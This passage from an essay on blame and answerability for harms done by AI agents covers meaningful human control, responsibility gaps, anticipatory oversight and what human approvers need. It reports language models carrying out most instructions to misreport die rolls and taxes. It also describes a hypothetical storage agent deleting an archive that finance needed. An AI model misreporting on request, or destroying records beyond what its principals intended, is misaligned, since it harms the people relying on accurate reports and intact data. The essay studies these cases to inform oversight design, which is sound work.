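The worry about scapegoats has some experimental support. A paper on meaningful human control from TU Delft's AiTech, published in *AI and Ethics*, describes a study of partially automated cars in which participants mainly blamed the driver for crashes, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid them. The researchers call this a culpability gap. Unlike the participants, who had nothing to gain from blaming the driver, a manager who has just widened an agent's access has a good deal to gain from blaming the colleague who approved its actions.

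### Meaningful human control

The fourth step considers only the approver and leaves out everyone who made a decision earlier. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven included those people in their 2018 theory of meaningful human control, which they developed for autonomous weapons and which Baum and colleagues apply to agents. The theory has two requirements, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. A program can give the right answers without doing this. One image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A storage agent that removes every folder nobody has opened for a year has the same fault, because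 it responds to dates rather than to whether anyone needs the files.

The reasons also differ in how close they are to an action. Baum and colleagues call the immediate reasons proximal, and the plans, values and duties behind them distal. A self-driving car may brake and merge perfectly and still ignore its owner's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Permission prompts mostly let an approver check the proximal reasons.

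Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them to account for those effects. If the programmers know a weapon's limits but think only the army is responsible for its use, and the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets both conditions. The PocketOS deletion came close to this, since Railway knew about the missing delay but PocketOS had to answer to the customers.

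A person can be to blame for a harm without having control at the moment it happens. Hart's captain may have been too drunk to steer through the storm, but he was to blame because he had chosen to drink. The manager was in a meeting when the agent deleted the archive, but he had chosen the agent's access three days earlier, with plenty of time to think. He couldn't have known that the agent would delete this archive, but he could easily have foreseen that it might delete something important. In cases like this, wide scope moves the blame from the person who approved the action to the person who chose the scope.

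### Where tracing stops

Tracing blame back to an earlier choice is fair only if that choice was itself careless or worse. Every harm an agent does traces back to somebody's decision to use it, so if that decision were enough for blame, principals would be to blame for all of those harms, which would amount to strict liability.

It also doesn't apply to an employee who had no part in the choice. The colleague didn't set the agent's access, and as far as anyone knows, neither did the engineer in the Amazon outage. Such people still have a duty to check what they can. An airline pilot, for example, should find out before take-off whether the cockpit systems will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. But he has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if they did their jobs badly, they are to blame rather than him.

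Someone who did choose the scope may have been unable to know its effects. Suppose the manager had read the storage company's manual, which said that deleted files stay in the bin for ninety days and mentioned no exception. He would then have a partial excuse, because he could hardly have known that the deletion was permanent. But he could still have asked the departments before giving an agent access to their folders. Whoever wrote the manual would be to blame for the missing exception, if they were careless. If everyone in the chain took reasonable care, tracing gives us no one to blame.

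In practice, attempts to trace blame may fail even when somebody is at fault. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, point out that a supervisor may see only an agent's final output, while the important events happened earlier and another company controls the logs. An organisation that wants to trace blame fairly has to secure access to those logs before it starts the agent.

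### Is there really a gap?

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, doubts that such gaps are much to worry about. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. She couldn't predict or control what it did, but she is clearly to blame. Königs concludes that no responsibility gap can arise when a harm results from carelessness or malice.

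Believers in responsibility gaps must therefore either say that a machine's autonomy excuses even careless people, which is very implausible, or identify careful behaviour that would be blameless with an autonomous machine but blameworthy with an ordinary one. Königs thinks nobody has yet identified such behaviour. He also thinks that any remaining gaps would do little damage, because careless people would still face blame, punishment and claims for compensation, and so would still have reason to take care. It might even be fair to make someone pay for a harm that wasn't their fault.

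The main weakness of this argument is that Königs's engineer designs, builds, programs and operates the vehicle alone. Königs makes him work alone to avoid the "problem of many hands", in which many people each contribute a little to an outcome. But agents normally do involve many people. The manager, the colleague, the storage company and the agent's supplier may each have been slightly careless or not careless at all. And blame encourages care only if it reaches the right person. If only the colleague is blamed, the manager learns that he can widen the agent's access without being blamed himself.

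The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that killing enemies without anyone being responsible treats them like vermin. Königs also replies to this argument, saying that armies can show respect in other ways, such as by putting up monuments, and that saving lives matters more. This is a reasonable reply about symbols, but surviving victims may need somebody who can explain the decision and reverse it.

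Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go further and deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that in every apparent gap, either a human is indirectly to blame because of an earlier decision, or the harm was an accident and blame isn't fitting.

They prefer to talk about control gaps, which they introduced in an earlier paper, *The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023). A control gap is a mismatch between the causal control an artificial agent has and the moral control it should have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. The storage agent can destroy a company's records but can't reliably recognise why it shouldn't. This gap exists before anything goes wrong. If it exposes others to unacceptable risk, people have a duty to close it, for example through safety engineering or meaningful human control.

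This change of subject is useful because people can still do something about a control gap, whereas after a harm they can only argue about who was responsible. But someone has to be assigned the duty to close the gap. In the storage case, the manager, the engineer and the supplier could each have closed it, and each could have assumed that another would. It also seems too quick to call a harm an accident if a company knowingly accepted the risk because the agent saved it money. Even if nobody deserves blame for such a harm, the victim can reasonably demand an explanation.

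### Taking responsibility by choice

Someone can volunteer to take responsibility for a harm. In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Maximilian Kiener, a co-author of Baum's, assumes that some AI systems create responsibility gaps. He asks whether people can close them by what they say, much as a patient makes an operation permissible by consenting to it. He argues that people can make themselves answerable for a harm this way, even after it has happened. A director might tell the finance department, "This was our agent, and I will answer for what it did." She would then owe them an explanation, but that alone wouldn't make her deserve punishment.

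Relying on overseers to volunteer to take responsibility for things beyond their control has some appeal, since people often admire leaders who do this. Van de Poel and Sand, in *Responsibility beyond Control*, treat it as often praiseworthy but not required. But if it is voluntary, victims can't count on anyone doing it.

A more serious objection is that an employer can pressure its staff into accepting responsibility. Suppose the colleague had to sign a form accepting responsibility for everything the agent did on his shift. If his signature were enough to make him responsible, the company could make scapegoats of its staff by having them sign forms. So taking responsibility should count only when the person is free to decline and knows enough to make an informed decision, conditions the director meets better than the colleague does.

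### Anticipatory oversight

Baum and colleagues treat answerability as a duty that comes with a role, so it doesn't depend on anyone volunteering. In their September 2026 account, a principal who reviews every action loses the benefit of having an agent, and one who reviews only overall patterns finds problems after they have done harm. They conclude that she should do much of her overseeing beforehand, by writing what they call a normative agenda. The agenda sets out the agent's purposes, its limits, the conditions for handing back to a person, which purpose takes priority in a conflict, and which values and duties should guide the agent when the rules don't settle a case.

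When the overseer then inspects the agent's work, she learns what she had failed to write down. In one example, a research leader's agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to several correspondents, each time for a good reason. The leader realises that she wants a stricter confidentiality rule than her institution's only when she sees all the messages together.

For this to work, the agent's software must represent reasons and exceptions as well as fixed rules. It must keep records that she can realistically compare with the agenda, and it must apply her revisions promptly. Baum and colleagues think current systems do not meet these requirements. They say that if high-risk agents need anticipatory oversight, organisations should postpone using them until the software can support it.

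Baum and colleagues argue that the principal has a duty to explain herself after a harm. They call this duty "strict moral answerability" because it holds even if she couldn't have foreseen what happened. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can't be answerable for an action if they had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. Baum and colleagues reply that she had an opportunity earlier, when she could have taken precautions against harms of that type. She still isn't open to blame if her answer shows that she did nothing wrong, or that she did but has an excuse.

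| What happened | Who must answer | Who is open to blame |
|---|---|---|
| The agenda and inspections were reasonable, but harm occurred anyway | The principal | Not the principal |
| The principal was careless in writing, inspecting or revising the agenda | The principal | The principal, unless she has an excuse |
| The agenda was reasonable, but the software failed to follow it | The provider, and possibly the principal too | The provider, if it was careless |

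Several people can each be fully answerable for the same harm, so usually too many people must answer for it rather than none. The victim always has someone to ask for an explanation, and that person may turn out to be blameless, so there is no need to choose between harms that no one answers for and scapegoats.

However, explaining and being blamed are harder to separate in an office than in a philosophy paper. A junior employee who has to account for three lost archives in a year will probably suffer for it even if all his explanations are good. Baum and colleagues admit that agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control, and that employers may dictate the contents of an agenda. Their account covers a single human principal, not an institution or a group of people who share oversight. Under it, a principal who gives an agent access to every department must answer for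 that, but it offers much less guidance about a colleague who inherited the arrangement and had to approve the results.

### When safety removes the choice

Software could protect both the archive and the colleague by removing the dangerous options from his screen. But the fewer options he has, the less the outcome depends on him. So a restriction that makes an agent safer can undermine one reason for having an overseer, which is to have somebody responsible.

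Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied this dilemma in *Don't blame me* by having 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten flights. When the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, an alarm sounded, and ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The person had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. One group could choose from all six actions. For the others, a simulated AI greyed out the actions it rated unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine flights, it never removed the correct action. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one crash. Participants then rated how responsible they felt on a seven-point scale.

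Only the people with a single available action felt less responsible than the rest. They also decided faster and chose the right action more often. Reducing the choice from six actions to four or two made no measurable difference to responsibility, speed or accuracy, so the restriction improved safety only when it left no real choice. All the groups rated the responsibility of the drone's developer about the same, which suggests that the people with a single action did not shift theirs to the developer.

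Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options as long as a meaningful choice remains. They warn against pseudo-choices, which look like options but can't change the outcome. They also question having a human overseer at all if safety improves only when that person has nothing to decide.

A permission prompt closely resembles the version with one action, because the approver can only accept or reject the action. People given that version rejected the action about 3% of the time. But rejecting it couldn't save the drone, whereas refusing a deletion leaves the file in place. A prompt with only two buttons can therefore offer a real choice if refusing is safe.

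The study measured how responsible people felt, not how responsible they were. Nobody could have prevented the last crash, yet people who had several useless options felt more responsible than those who had one. So a company could probably make its overseers feel responsible by adding buttons that do nothing. The participants weren't drone experts, and no real drone was at risk, so professionals might feel differently.

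### Vague goals

A person who sets a task vaguely can also make it harder to say who was at fault. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6, so people could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they had rolled. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported ten rolls themselves or had a machine do it. A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave similar results.

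| How people reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Gave the machine a rule for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People who wrote rules had to tell the machine to report a 2 as a 6, while people who used the dial could turn it towards profit without specifying a lie. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, which may exaggerate the difference, but the pattern was the same when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead.

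A broad written task such as "cut costs" looks a lot like the dial but may be less tempting, perhaps because people have to put what they want into words. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, which is how most people instruct agents, only about a quarter asked for any cheating. They asked for no more of it from machines than from people.

The bigger difference was between human and AI assistants. In the die-roll test and a similar one about taxes, the humans carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 95% in the die-roll test and 60% in the tax test. These were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may refuse more often. The most effective remedy was to add an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions.

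This suggests that a vague task shouldn't excuse the principal who set it. If she could escape blame by not knowing the method, her safest instruction would be the vaguest one. She can still set a broad task, but she should say which ways of achieving it are forbidden. Suppose the manager told the agent to cut the bill by 30%, "whatever it takes". He didn't tell it to delete records that finance needed, but he chose an instruction that let him avoid thinking about them. It would be unfair to blame the colleague who received the resulting list for that choice.

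### What an approver needs

Jenkins and colleagues say that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, access to information, the authority to act and procedures to follow. Fair blame requires similar things, most of which follow from the control and knowledge conditions.

An approver has control only if she can stop the agent before the harm becomes irreversible. The agent must not be able to get around her refusal, and she must be free to refuse without penalty. If refusing means losing a bonus or a good appraisal, she is under pressure, and if she could lose her job, she has something close to the excuse of coercion. A company that rates approvers by how many requests they clear in an hour indirectly penalizes any refusal that takes time to investigate.

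To meet the knowledge condition, she needs information, in terms she understands, about what the action will do, whom it affects and whether anyone can undo it. She also needs enough time to use that information. Even a perfect report on each of 120 folders is of little use if she has to read them all in 15 minutes. Without information and time, it is hard to claim that she should have known.

She also needs a say in the agent's scope, since tracing often leads back to it. She doesn't have to choose every setting. It may be enough that she can narrow the agent's access, slow it down or decline to oversee it. Without such a say, she isn't to blame for harms that the scope made likely, but she can still be to blame for a reckless approval. If the colleague had seen a warning that finance needed the archive and approved anyway, the fact that his manager had set the permissions would not excuse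 him.

An approver who lacks one of these things through her own fault can't use that as an excuse. If the engineer chooses to run twenty agents and then has no time to read their requests, she is to blame for choosing twenty. If her company assigns her the twenty, whoever designed the job is to blame.

The colleague could have stopped the agent by refusing the batch. But he had no say in its access, and he had only seven or eight seconds for each folder and an uninformative folder name to go on. He also knew that his manager wanted faster savings, though whether refusing would have hurt him depends on the manager. It is fair to ask him how he reviewed the batch, but not to blame him for the loss. The manager chose the agent's access, had three days to reconsider it and could have stopped the agent at any time. He could also have asked finance in one email what it kept in its folders.
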